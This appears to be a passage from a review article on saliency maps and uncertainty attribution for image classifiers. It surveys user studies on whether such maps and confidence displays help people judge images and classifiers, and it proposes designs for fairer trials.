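None of the evaluations above included a weight randomisation test. In some cases, we can calculate what such a test could find. For example, an ensemble might consist of untrained linear models, each with independent random weights of mean 0 and standard deviation s. Gradient times input gives pixel i the attribution wᵢxᵢ, so the standard deviation across the ensemble is s × |xᵢ|, and the uncertainty map is a copy of the image. A single model's map would be noise in the shape of the image, but taking the standard deviation across the ensemble removes the noise.

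The map correctly shows that bright pixels cause most of the disagreement between these models. But the example also shows that a recognisable uncertainty map is not evidence that the networks have learned anything. Bley and colleagues' diagonal map also highlights bright pixels when it uses gradient times input, because for linear models each pixel's value equals xᵢ² times the variance of its weight.

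Gradient times input always leaves pixels with the value 0 blank, and their uncertainty is also 0, so a black lesion could look like the most certain part of the image. Bley and colleagues had this problem when they used LRP to explain forecasts of electricity prices. They solved it by giving the networks each value x in four forms (1 − x, 1 + x, 2 − x and 2 + x), which can't all be zero. This solution requires training the networks on the new inputs, so it doesn't help a hospital that has already installed its classifier.

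Other methods have different faults. UA-Backprop's final step can use any saliency method, so its maps can be no more specific to a class than that method's. Perez and colleagues' path avoids images unlike the training data, but it needs an autoencoder that can produce realistic pictures. A pixel's share of the uncertainty also doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would make the classifier more certain. The learned mask comes closest to testing the classifier directly, since it measures the effect of blurring a region, but it doesn't show the effect of any other change.

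A developer could test any of these maps by computing the same map for an ensemble of untrained networks. If a guided backpropagation map had an equally low coefficient of variation in the trained and untrained ensembles, its low spread would not be evidence of what the trained networks had learned. For uncertainty attribution, the comparison should use values that haven't been rescaled, because randomisation changes the total uncertainty and rescaling would hide that change. The closest existing result to this test is Bley and colleagues' experiment with glasses and hats. They trained the networks further instead of randomising the weights, and the maps changed in the place where the networks had learned something new.

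## Whether saliency maps help people

A saliency map can describe a classifier accurately without helping the person looking at it. Researchers test whether maps help by giving people a task, showing maps to some of them, and comparing how well the groups do. In some tasks, people judge the image, for example by naming the bird in a photograph or deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture. In others, they judge the classifier, for example by predicting its answer to a new image or noticing that it relies on a shortcut. Most of the evidence that maps help comes from tasks where people judge the classifier.

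### What 68 user studies found

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies from 52 publications, based on a literature search in February 2024. Each study used a real attribution method on a real neural network and measured what people did, such as how many questions they answered correctly. Müller left out studies that only asked people whether they liked or trusted the maps, because people often like explanations that don't improve their work. Most participants were laypeople recruited online, and only six studies used experts in the type of image shown, such as radiologists.

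Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no maps, 26 reported a benefit, 14 a cost and 33 no effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find, for instance, that maps helped with some images and not with others. Müller warns against reading much into these counts, since they ignore how large or consistent the effects were. The review also kept weak studies in, and only about half of the 68 reported any statistical analysis. The differences between tasks are more informative:

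| What people had to do | Effect of maps |
|---|---|
| Find a bias or bug in the AI | The most consistent benefits, though people sometimes misread the maps |
| Learn how the AI correctly tells similar classes apart | Helped |
| Understand why the AI confuses similar classes | No help |
| Classify everyday objects | No convincing benefit |
| Classify difficult images, including medical ones | Usually no benefit |
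| Learn to classify difficult images, with maps as feedback during training | Helped |

The experiments with planted shortcuts belong in the first row. In those experiments, maps made people more doubtful of a flawed classifier but did not make them reject it.

Maps also helped people judge the AI mostly when its answer was wrong, but helped them judge the image only when the AI's answer was right. This makes sense because a map that highlights an odd part of the image is a useful warning about the classifier, but someone looking for a tumour needs the map to highlight the tumour.

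In 19 of 25 studies, people did worse with an ordinary saliency map than with an extended version or an alternative, such as similar images from the training data. Müller notes that researchers often design these comparisons to show the advantages of a new method, so these results may overstate how much worse ordinary maps are.

### Predicting what a classifier will do

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 photographs, participants could study 12 similar ones and see how the network had classified them. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of those 12, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. No participant saw a map of the photograph they were making a prediction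 about.

People who saw maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, the difference was less than one extra correct answer per person. The maps accounted for about 6% of the variation between participants. Showing the network's class scores had no significant effect.

Most participants overestimated the network's accuracy. They predicted that it would be correct in 67% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was correct only 43% of the time. Across all participants, predictions were right 79.4% of the time when the network recognised the animal, 36.7% when it missed the animal, and 46.9% when it reported one that wasn't there.

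The paper's conclusion gives different figures for the network's errors, 43.8% for missed animals and 49.2% for false reports, apparently because these cover only the people who saw maps. If so, people without maps must have scored about 30% and 45%, and the two groups did equally well when the network was right. The maps then helped only when the network was wrong, as we would expect from Müller's review. Even with maps, though, people predicted those mistakes slightly less often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

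Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people could learn a classifier's rules from maps and then apply them. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps. One group saw no maps while learning. A control group saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image, computed without the classifier. The experiments involved 1,150 people, and after screening, the team analysed about 240 for each of three tasks:

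- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves people can't tell apart by shape.
- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly, averaged over the three sessions.

| Maps seen while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
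|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Control (no access to the classifier) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no maps. For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients were significantly better. No method helped with foxes. Grad-CAM improved predictions by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves but had the lowest score in the table for foxes, so a user study with only one task can make a method look much more or less useful than it would on another task.

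Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed with the foxes because a saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. People can work out the rule for huskies and wolves when a map highlights snow, but when it highlights a fox's ears, which both kinds of fox have, they can't tell whether the network is responding to the ears' length, shape or colour.

To test this idea, the team measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar they were, the less the maps helped. The correlation was strong, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. One alternative explanation, that people can't learn from a classifier's mistakes, looks unlikely because the maps helped in the husky task, where half of the answers were also wrong.

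### Deciding whether to accept an answer

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its answer. This decision combines the two kinds of task, because they need to judge the image to know whether the classifier is right.

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a network had classified photographs correctly. Every participant saw each photograph with the network's answer and confidence score. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the small regions that best preserve the class score. Others saw a map of the main object, made by a program with no access to the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class.

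| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main object, found without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images worked best, and Grad-CAM made practically no difference. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or similar images than with the confidence score alone.

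These percentages come from an unusually hard set of photographs. The network classified only a third of them correctly, misclassified another third, and misclassified the rest because of tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels. Someone who rejected every answer would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dog breeds.

The researchers also estimated the results for an ordinary mix of photographs. For comparison, they used a rule that accepts the network's answer if its confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8% of the time, people shown only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and people shown maps scored another two to four percentage points higher. That range includes maps made without the classifier, so some of the gain may come from drawing attention to the object rather than from information about the network.

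On ordinary photographs of dogs, the threshold rule scored 81.1%, and people did worse with every kind of map. The paper concludes that maps hurt the combined performance of people and AI on this task. But people who saw only the confidence score also did worse than the rule, which means much of the drop came from letting laypeople overrule a network that classifies dogs better than they do. People who saw similar training images scored 82.9%, higher than the rule.

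Eleven machine learning researchers then did the ImageNet task. The five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.0%, and the six who saw similar images averaged 76.7%. The sample is too small to settle much, and everyone in it had some kind of explanation, but the results don't suggest that expertise makes Grad-CAM more useful.

In *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) separated knowledge of the image from knowledge of the AI more cleanly. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations, and ran 19 studies with 50 people each. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird with four Grad-CAM maps, each for a different species. They had to choose the map for the correct species and the map for the species the network had predicted. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

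| | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People found the correct species | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| People found the network's answer | 69.2% | 53.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird photograph, people shown the maps could identify the network's answer more than half of the time, but they did no better than guessing at picking the correct one. The difference was smaller on ImageNet photographs, at 35.6% for the network's answer and 30.0% for the correct one.

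In another task, people saw one answer with one map and said whether they believed the answer. For birds, they believed 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. If half of the answers are right, their judgments are correct 52.6% of the time for birds and 57.8% for ImageNet.

Participants valued the explanations even though these barely helped them spot errors. On average, they would switch to a classifier without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk uses, such as driving.

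*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, on which opinions differ widely. That objection concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It is weaker for the task of choosing between four maps, because that task has a right answer.

### Over-reliance and attention

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong answers, and their participants did believe wrong answers at a high rate, 67.2%. But the study had no group without explanations, because people who saw neither class names nor maps would have had nothing to judge by. Some participants may be inclined to say yes, so the study can't show how much of this trust the maps caused.

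Nguyen and colleagues did have a group without maps, and their results with deliberately altered photographs are better evidence. With photographs of dogs, people who saw a map or similar images tended to accept more wrong answers than people who saw only the confidence score. With photographs of everyday ImageNet objects, people with maps did at least as well as those without. This suggests that maps are most likely to cause over-reliance when people can't check the answer.

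A likely reason is that people take a sensible-looking map as confirmation that the label is right. Grad-CAM often highlights the main object whether or not the network labels it correctly. Someone who sees a dog highlighted next to the label "Gordon setter" may feel reassured. But the map shows only that the network responded to the dog, and it would look much the same if the dog were a Bernese mountain dog. Müller describes a study in which well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In another study, people with maps agreed more often with the AI's low-confidence answers and less often with its high-confidence ones.

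Developers can make a similar mistake. According to Müller, AI experts who found an apparent bug using a few maps sometimes stopped looking for other bugs. They had confirmed their suspicion, but a few examples couldn't show whether the bug affected the whole dataset.

In a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, as Müller reports it, saliency maps made physicians more accurate when a disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients. With the usual rescaling, even a healthy patient's map has a bright area, and a physician may reasonably assume that the area is meaningful. Müller's review covers few studies with clinicians, and in most of them, maps didn't improve diagnoses. Another reason for caution is that maps match a radiologist's markings less closely than another radiologist's markings do.

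The main benefit of a saliency map can also be that it draws attention to part of an image. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features they thought the network was sensitive to. Localised features that a map could highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features mentioned by people who saw maps and 55% of those mentioned by people who didn't. Maps had a far larger effect on the features participants mentioned than on their predictions. People who saw maps also talked relatively less about general properties such as colour and image quality, which may matter to a network but are hard to show on a map.

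Research on visual inspection has long found that correct highlights help people find targets, while misplaced ones make them miss targets or report targets that aren't there. Müller suggests that maps rarely help with ordinary classification because people don't need help finding a dog in a photograph. Small defects and faint lesions are harder to find, but the review had to exclude studies of these tasks because they compared people who had both the AI's answer and a map with people who had neither, so the benefit of the map couldn't be separated from the benefit of the answer.

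The evidence therefore favours using saliency maps to find out which parts of an image a classifier relies on, particularly when it may be relying on something outside the object. It also favours using them to teach people which details distinguish similar species, provided the classifier is right. It doesn't favour showing them to people who have to name an object or make a diagnosis, or who want to know why a classifier confuses two things that look alike.

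### Colours and display styles

The same attributions can give different impressions depending on how software displays them. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three styles: a heatmap, contour lines like those on a hiking map, and a mask that shows every pixel above a cut-off equally. They assigned 30 people to each style. For each of 60 images, participants saw nine versions of one Grad-CAM map with different display settings and selected those that captured the object well.

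People were more tolerant of maps that spilled over the object's edges than of maps that covered only part of it. They accepted 3.6 of nine versions on average when the map covered too much, and 2.4 when it covered too little. The style mattered most for maps that covered too much:

| Display style | Versions accepted, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Contours | 4.2 |
| Heatmap | 3.9 |
| Mask | 2.6 |

A heatmap fades towards the edges, so people can discount the faint parts outside the object, which they can't do with a mask.

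The cut-off also changed people's judgements. They preferred low cut-offs, which enlarge the highlighted area, when a map covered too little of the object, and higher ones when it covered too much. A designer can therefore make a badly placed map look well placed without changing the classifier or the attributions. This is worrying if people treat a highlighted object as a sign that the classifier's answer is correct.

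Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether any style leads to better decisions, but a study of radiologists diagnosing bone fractures, which Müller summarises, did. More experienced radiologists were more accurate with detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists were more accurate with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red and blue to distinguish evidence for a fracture from evidence against it. The red and blue map contains more information, but apparently in a form they couldn't easily use.

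### Whether technically better maps help more

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared people's performance with technical scores. They randomly assigned 166 people, mostly graduates in computing subjects, to see maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied maps of three images, estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on that class, and predicted which of six more images it would classify correctly.

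| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Technical scores on which the method was best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

People shown Grad-CAM maps estimated accuracy significantly better than people shown either of the other two methods, and made better predictions about single images than people shown LIME. But the differences were small, and without a group that saw no maps, we can't tell whether any of the methods helped. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups.

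Guided backpropagation did best on the technical scores, although its maps barely depend on which class the user asks about. Its lead may be larger than the table shows. The paper treats low "sparseness" as a sign of a concise map, but this ranks the three methods in exactly the opposite order to its other measure of conciseness. High sparseness probably indicates a concise map, in which case guided backpropagation did best on five scores.

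Kares and colleagues also tested whether people estimated a class's accuracy better when its maps had better technical scores. Better deletion scores and a larger share of attribution inside the object's box each went with better estimates for two of the three methods. For several other scores, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people shown Grad-CAM maps did better on classes whose maps were less stable. I wouldn't rely on any of these relationships, because each method had only 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between participants but not for differences in difficulty between classes.

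Earlier experiments found similar results. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between people's accuracy and three scores for how well a map located the object. For Grad-CAM on dog images, and for extremal perturbation on both datasets, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These figures cover only images that the network classified correctly, so they show that well-placed maps did little to make people accept right answers, but not whether such maps help people reject wrong ones. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between similar scores and people's confidence in an answer.

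Colin and colleagues compared how useful each method was to people with its deletion score, and found that the methods with the best scores were among the least useful. One reason may be that a map can rank pixels correctly and still look like a scatter of dots that people can't interpret.

Even deliberately bad maps often have little effect on how well people do a task. Müller describes several studies that found this after researchers distorted the maps or trained the classifier to focus on the background. The maps' quality mattered little because those people didn't need the maps. For example, someone who can't translate wrinkles into an exact age won't estimate age any better with a more accurate map of the wrinkles.

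The quality of a saliency map should matter more when people depend on it to find something. Müller cites as suggestive evidence a study of visual quality control with simulated AI. In that study, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights, and misplaced highlights did more harm than any other type of AI error.

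## Whether showing uncertainty helps people

People sometimes accept a classifier's wrong answer because its saliency map looks sensible. Telling them how uncertain the classifier is should reduce this, because they could then accept its confident answers and check the others. Researchers have tested this several times with a single confidence number, but much less often with uncertainty in an explanation or on a map.

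### A single confidence figure

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people named the objects in noisy photographs, choosing from 16 classes. Each person classified 192 images, first alone and then again after seeing a classifier's advice. The study used three classifiers, one worse than people at the task, one about as good and one better. Roughly half the participants saw the classifier's confidence in every class, shown as shades of green, and the rest saw only its top answer.

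With the worst classifier, showing confidence lowered the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the best one it raised them by 14%, and with the middle one it made no significant difference. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time when shown the worst classifier's confidence and about 73% when shown the best one's.

The display also raised the odds that people would abandon their first answer by 56% when the worst classifier advised them, and lowered those odds by 30% when the best one did. People with the best classifier changed their answers less often but ended up more accurate, so they were probably choosing better when to follow it. Some of these effects may come from seeing the classifier's second and third choices, which the display also showed, rather than from seeing its confidence.

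The researchers suspect that poor calibration caused the harm. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Suppose a person has a 70% chance of naming an object correctly, and the display shows that the classifier has 90% confidence in a different answer. Switching is a good decision if the classifier is right 90% of the time at that confidence, but if it is right only 60% of the time, a person who switches gives up the better answer.

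The worst classifier had the largest calibration error, probably because it wasn't trained on noisy images. But it was also the least accurate, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of calibration and accuracy.

A classifier's confidence can be well calibrated and still not help people decide which answers to check. A classifier that reports 80% confidence for every image and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

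Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, tested high-quality uncertainty estimates on tables of data, not images. In their first experiment, 445 people each made 40 judgements, such as whether a student would pass a course. One group had no help, one saw an AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with its uncertainty. The prediction improved accuracy a lot, and adding the uncertainty improved it slightly further (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy best when they saw the uncertainty.

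A second experiment, with 600 people, compared showing a single value with showing a range, and one chart style with another. Neither choice made a significant difference.

Seeing the AI's uncertainty helped people, but rarely enough for them to beat the AI. Only 2 of 150 people beat it when they saw just the prediction, and 7 of 148 did when they also saw the uncertainty. Almost everyone would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction.

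Marusich and colleagues used the correct answers to choose and check their uncertainty estimates, which isn't possible for new cases. They checked the estimates with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and found low scores for right predictions and high scores for wrong ones. This is a weak check, because the result is almost automatic with two classes. A right prediction gives the true class a probability above 0.5 and so scores below 0.25, while a wrong one scores above 0.25. Even an overconfident model that assigned 99% probability to every answer it chose would pass.

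How uncertainty is shown may matter more when there are many possible answers. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked eight possible replies and showed its confidence in each as either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI's first choice was wrong and its second choice was correct.

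| Email | Display for the wrong and the correct reply | Correct with traffic lights | Correct with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | Yellow and red, or 0.50 and 0.24 | 84% | 96% |
| Ninth | Yellow and yellow, or 0.57 and 0.43 | 88% | 66% |

The red light may have steered people away from the correct reply to the sixth email. For the ninth, people who saw two yellow lights had to decide for themselves, while the numbers still favoured the wrong reply. These explanations are plausible but tentative, because none of the differences would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing so many emails. Every group in the study was also shown uncertainty in some form, so the study can't show whether either format was better than none.

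### Lower confidence without better decisions

Uncertainty displays can make people less confident in their decisions without improving those decisions. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 nurses and shift planners forecasts of a hospital ward's staffing needs. Adding uncertainty bands lowered their average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Their answers to questions about the forecasts were about as accurate as before.

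Many participants misread the bands. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly chosen ones, they scored 0.94 for identifying the days that required action, but only 0.38 for the days with the least uncertain forecasts and 0.31 for those with the most uncertain. They could answer the other questions without considering uncertainty, so the bands were unlikely to improve those answers.

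A drop in confidence can be appropriate if people were overconfident, but it should be larger for decisions that are likely to be wrong. Suppose a person feels 80% sure of every answer, but is right about 95% of easy images and 50% of hard ones. A useful display would raise their confidence on the easy images and lower it on the hard ones. A display that lowered it to 60% on both would only make them hesitate, or ask for a second opinion as often on easy images as on hard ones.

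### Uncertainty in an explanation

In *Show or Suppress?* (2021), Wang, Zhang and Lim studied uncertainty in explanations. Participants used five chemical measurements and an AI's quality score to decide whether to accept or reject wines. Most also saw how much each measurement contributed to the score. The measurements had margins of error, which made these attributions uncertain.

The researchers compared ordinary attributions with two alternatives. "Show" added a margin of error to each attribution. "Suppress" reduced the attributions of uncertain measurements and shifted some of the difference to the other measurements. For one wine, whose alcohol reading had a margin of error of one percentage point, "Suppress" reduced alcohol's attribution from 2.5 to 1.3.

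The team analysed data from 131 people, who each judged 15 wines with each of two versions. With ordinary attributions, people made 12.6 correct decisions on average and took 15.3 seconds per wine. When shown the margins, they took 19.7% longer, with no improvement in correctness, trust or confidence. Suppressing uncertain attributions raised the average to 13.9 correct decisions and increased trust, and people took no longer than with ordinary attributions.

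However, the AI's score was on the correct side of the cut-off for every wine, so the correct decision was always the one that agreed with the AI, and anyone who copied it would have been right 15 times out of 15. Suppression might also make people accept wrong answers more often, as Wang, Zhang and Lim expect.

Suppression can also hide what the model is doing. If a score depends on an unreliable alcohol reading, a user needs to know that. A saliency map that faded every pixel with an uncertain attribution would have the same problem.

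In interviews, 12 people showed other difficulties with the margins. After seeing them, one person thought the overall score was less certain, although the margins only broke down a total that was already on the screen. Another used a wide margin to read a slightly negative attribution as positive, which fitted her own view. The first mistake could easily happen with uncertainty attribution too, since it also divides a known total among features.

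Antorán and colleagues ran the closest thing to a user test of uncertainty attribution, again with tabular data. They showed people one record that a model was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, then asked whether the model would be certain about a new record. People were right 82% of the time when CLUE had generated the certain record from the uncertain one, 62% when the certain record was a random example or one chosen by a person, and 53% when it came from a simple linear approximation of the model. CLUE helped people predict the model's uncertainty, but they didn't have to make decisions with the model's help.

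People seem to want explanations of uncertainty. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (2022) presents a method that highlights the words that make a text classifier less confident, and 71% of evaluators wanted this information in addition to an ordinary explanation. But as with saliency maps, the fact that people want the information doesn't mean it would help them.

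### Uncertainty maps in radiotherapy

The experiments with pixel-level maps come from segmentation, not classification. Before radiotherapy, software outlines the organs on a scan and an oncologist corrects the outlines. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues, 2025), four experienced oncologists corrected outlines of the prostate and rectum for 35 patients, first without an uncertainty map and then, at least four weeks later, with one. They started from the same original outlines both times. The map showed how much the outputs of ten networks varied at each point.

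Three of the oncologists worked 14 to 33% faster with the map, saving up to two minutes per patient. The fourth only estimated the time and gave the same figure for both rounds. In the prostate areas with the lowest uncertainty, the group changed half as many points as before. The group was slightly less confident in the final prostate outlines.

Although the researchers had expected the oncologists to concentrate on the uncertain areas, the main change was that they left alone the areas where the networks agreed. Leaving these areas unchanged saves time if the networks are right there, but their agreement is limited evidence that they are, because any two of them shared eight ninths of their training scans. The study had no independent measure of accuracy, so it can't show whether the oncologists stopped making unnecessary changes or stopped correcting mistakes.

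The oncologists also always used the map second, so they may have worked faster because they had practised. Maruccio, Simões and colleagues (2026) found a practice effect in *Impact of uncertainty maps on manual editing of rectal cancer segmentation*. Six clinicians edited outlines for ten patients in two sessions, with and without simulated uncertainty maps. Editing time and the amount of change were about the same with and without the maps, but both fell significantly in the second session. Practice could therefore explain much of what Rogowski and colleagues found, including the smaller number of changes.

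The clinicians in the newer study had little trust in the maps and used them mainly to confirm decisions. In both studies the outlines were already good, which left little room for improvement. Maps might be more useful for harder cases, such as the brain tumours in UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis?* (2026). Some of those tumours lie next to structures that obscure their edges.

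Nobody appears to have tested whether maps that attribute a classifier's uncertainty to pixels help people make decisions. The radiotherapy results can't answer this question, because an oncologist who sees an uncertain stretch of outline knows to check it and perhaps redraw it, while a radiologist who sees which pixels make a diagnosis uncertain has no obvious next step. The radiologist could examine the area more closely, order another scan or ignore the classifier, and the map doesn't show which would be best.

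Uncertainty can also be useful without being displayed. RSNA's *AI improves mammogram interpretation* (2025) describes a strategy in which AI alone reads the mammograms it is certain about, 38% of the total, and radiologists read the rest. This reduced the radiologists' workload to 61.9% of its original level and left the cancer detection rate practically unchanged. A hospital considering an uncertainty map should therefore ask whether it would help more than sending the uncertain cases to a specialist.

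### What a fair trial would compare

A trial of uncertainty maps should add one kind of information at a time, so that any benefit has a clear source:

| What people see with the image | What the group is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Measures how well people do alone |
| Prediction | Shows the effect of the answer itself |
| Prediction and confidence figure | Shows whether the figure adds anything |
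| Prediction, figure and saliency map | Shows whether a map of the evidence adds anything |
| Prediction, figure and uncertainty map | Shows whether a map of the uncertainty adds anything |

A sixth group could see the figure with a map made without the classifier, to check whether any benefit comes only from drawing attention to parts of the image.

*Why not both?* (2023) used part of this design, comparing explanations plus uncertainty estimates with uncertainty estimates alone. People in the explanation group had to pass a short quiz on how to read the explanations. The quiz is sensible, but if only one group has to pass it, that group may end up with more capable or careful people. A fair trial would give every group an equally difficult quiz.

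Every group should also practise on the same images. *In Automation We Trust* (Iuzzolino, Umada and colleagues, 2020) tested seven displays of an image classifier's confidence. It found that the images people practised on, and the order they saw them in, probably affected trust more than the display did. People who had practised only on high-confidence images later changed fewer of the classifier's labels.

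Researchers should measure calibration on the same kind of images that participants will judge, because an uncertainty estimate that is calibrated on clear photographs may not be calibrated on noisy ones. They also need correct answers that don't depend on the classifier or the participants, such as biopsy results. If the same people test several displays, researchers should vary the order and use different images for each display.

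Trials should report results separately for the classifier's right and wrong answers, because a display that makes people reject everything would seem to work very well if only the wrong answers were counted. This requires a large trial. If a classifier is right 85% of the time, a person who judges 40 images will see only about six errors. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in how often people reject wrong answers, a trial needs about 390 decisions on wrong answers per group. That means at least 65 people per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Four oncologists or six clinicians are far too few, so a trial with specialists would probably have to recruit from several hospitals.
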